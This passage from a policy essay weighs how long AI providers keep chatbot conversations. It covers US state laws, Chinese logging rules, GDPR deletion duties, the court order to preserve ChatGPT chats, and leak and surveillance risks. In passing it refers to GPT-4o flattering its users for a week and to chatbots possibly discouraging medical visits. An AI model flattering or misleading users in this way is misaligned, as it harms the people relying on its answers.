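New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep their test results, in enough detail for others to repeat the tests, for as long as a model was in use and five years afterwards. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's. Even the original rule covered tests before and during release, so it would have helped to preserve records like Anthropic's hacking transcripts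 but not chats in which a user received bad advice.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Auditors need evidence, so audits could push companies to keep more records. But if a developer deletes conversations after 30 days, an annual auditor can read only about a twelfth of that year's conversations. None of the three state laws appears to require developers to keep interaction logs.

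### China

Since 2017, China's Cybersecurity Law has required network operators, including companies that offer chatbots online, to record how their networks run and any security incidents, and to keep the relevant logs for at least six months. The law doesn't make clear whether these logs must include the full text of every conversation.

Under China's 2023 measures on generative AI, a provider that finds someone using its service for illegal activity must act against the user, keep records and report to the authorities. China's 2025 labelling rules let a user request AI-made content without a visible label, but the provider must then keep logs about that user for at least six months.

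These duties mainly help the authorities trace what users did. The same logs could help an investigator find a fault in a model if they identify the model version and contain enough text, but the rules don't require either. The 2023 measures also limit what Chinese providers can store, because they forbid providers from collecting unnecessary personal information or unlawfully keeping inputs that could identify a user.

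### The duty to delete

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to almost every conversation that a provider can connect to a person. The AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, and its six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply if data-protection law provides otherwise.

Three GDPR principles apply to logs. A company must collect personal data for a specified purpose (purpose limitation), use no more than that purpose requires (data minimisation), and keep it in identifiable form no longer than the purpose requires (storage limitation). The GDPR does not set a number of days. A provider that wants to keep text for a year must be able to explain why 30 days would be too short and why a sample or a set of labels would not be enough. A possible future need is a poor explanation, although it is the reason a retrospective review needs old records.

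A provider could better justify keeping logs by stating that it keeps 1 in 2,000 conversations for twelve months to compare the safety of model versions, and by using the retention formula to show why a shorter period would miss the harms it wants to detect. It would also need a legal basis, probably its "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against users' interests.

The GDPR lets organisations store personal data for longer if they use it only for scientific research and protect it properly, and its preamble counts privately funded research as scientific research. European data-protection authorities have described research as a project that follows the methods and ethical standards of its field. A planned study of whether chatbots discourage people from making medical appointments could meet that description, but a general archive that a company calls "safety research" probably would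 not.

Investigators often need health data most, but these data are harder to keep legally. The GDPR bans the use of data about health, religion, sex life and some other subjects unless a specific exception applies, and a company's legitimate interests are not among the exceptions. One exception covers work on the safety of medicines and medical devices when a law provides for it, which lets drug regulators process reports of side effects. No similar law exists for harm from general chatbots, so a provider would probably need users' explicit consent or a law that permits the research.

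Users can also ask a company to erase their data. The company may refuse if the law requires it to keep the data, if it needs the data for a legal claim, or if erasure would seriously damage research. Deletions can distort the rate of harmful conversations in the remaining records. Suppose 6 in every 1,000 conversations are harmful, and users delete 20% of the harmful ones but 5% of the others. The remaining records would show about 5 per 1,000. Two model versions could still be compared if users deleted conversations at similar rates under both.

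### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

A court can override a company's deletion schedule. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The New York Times and other publishers, which are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, had suspected that people who used ChatGPT to read paid articles for free would delete those chats.

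The order required OpenAI to keep deleted and temporary chats beyond the usual 30 days for users of ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions, and for API customers without zero data retention. It did not affect the Enterprise and Edu versions.

OpenAI objected that the order broke its promises to users who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Some users tried to join the case, and one argued that the order created a nationwide surveillance programme. Wang rejected this argument because a private company was storing the data for a limited purpose in a lawsuit. The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in June.

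The general duty to keep chats ended on 26 September, after about four and a half months, under an agreement between the two sides that Wang approved in October. OpenAI went back to deleting chats within 30 days, except for certain accounts that the publishers had identified. It kept the chats it had already saved, which reached back to April because those from the 30 days before the order still existed. OpenAI said it stored this data separately, that only a small legal and security team could open it, and that it could use it only to meet legal obligations.

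The saved data therefore probably includes deleted chats from the week in April when GPT-4o flattered its users. Safety researchers might learn a lot from these chats, but they can't access them because use of the data is restricted to protect users.

In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a different set of conversations, a random sample of 20 million chats from December 2022 to November 2024 with identifying details removed. OpenAI argued that more than 99.99% of them were irrelevant to the case, but Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The sample came from the tens of billions of chats that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary course of business, so a user's words could reach the other side in a lawsuit without a preservation order.

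The case shows that a very large AI company can stop deletion across its consumer service, and that such a broad hold affects people with no connection to the dispute. A safety hold limited to the suspected model versions and types of use would affect far fewer people.

### The case against keeping conversations for long

People tell chatbots things that they don't tell their doctors or families, so a provider that keeps those conversations puts all of these users at risk, though most will never benefit from the archive. At ten million conversations a day, a provider accumulates 3.65 billion in a year, and a thief who gets in once can copy them all. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million lines of logs that included chat histories. If an employer reads about a user's addiction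 in leaked logs, the user can't undo that the way they could change a leaked password.

Police, prosecutors and opponents in a lawsuit can demand any records a company has kept. In 2022, police in Nebraska used a warrant to obtain Facebook messages in which a mother and her teenage daughter discussed an abortion, and courts later convicted both. Users can't know which topics will become dangerous, since they may write about an illness, a protest or their immigration status under one government and a later government may seek those records.

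The archive could also discourage people from raising sensitive subjects with chatbots. Jon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell sharply after the revelations about US government surveillance in June 2013, although reading those articles was legal. If people become similarly cautious with chatbots, someone with suicidal thoughts may not ask for help, and someone with a worrying mole may not mention it. The archive would then cause harm and also be less useful, because it would lack the conversations investigators most need.

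The EU's Court of Justice took this concern seriously in 2014, when it struck down a law that made phone and internet companies keep data about everyone's communications for between six months and two years. The data showed who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they had said. The court still thought that storing them was likely to make people feel constantly watched. A law that required AI companies to keep the full text of everyone's conversations would interfere with privacy much more.

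Finally, companies find new uses for data they already have. A provider may collect conversations to study safety and later want to use them to train models or sell advertising. Users are fully protected against all these risks only if the provider deletes the text.

### How far restrictions can answer these objections

The objections apply most strongly to keeping everything. The stratified sample described earlier contains 5,450 conversations a day, or about 2 million a year instead of 3.65 billion. A leak would still be serious, but it would put about 1,800 times fewer conversations at risk.

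Restricting access protects the sample from curious employees and some thieves. A provider can limit and record who opens the sample, and require two people to approve each search. It can also state the permitted uses in its contracts, so that using the sample for advertising would break a promise that users and regulators could enforce. These measures depend on the company following its own rules, and an outside auditor could check whether it does.

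Privacy promises do little against a court order. OpenAI's promise to delete chats did not stop Judge Wang's order to preserve them, and a promise to use a safety archive only for safety might not stop a later order. Removing names gives limited protection because the text itself can identify people.

Legislators could protect the archive directly, as they have protected health research data and aviation safety reports. In the United States, health researchers can hold a Certificate of Confidentiality, which generally bars them from giving identifiable data to a court or the police without the participant's consent. Pustozerova and colleagues point to EU aviation law, which requires people to report safety problems, requires authorities to remove identifying details, and protects those who report from punishment. A similar law for AI could let a provider keep a small sample for a fixed period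 and prevent anyone from using it against the people whose data it contains.

Such a law could also hurt a family that sues over a death, because the family might need the conversation that the law keeps out of court. Legislators could make an exception when a user, or the family of a user who has died, asks for that user's records. Self-censorship would be harder to prevent, because people would speak more freely only if they knew about the protection and trusted it.
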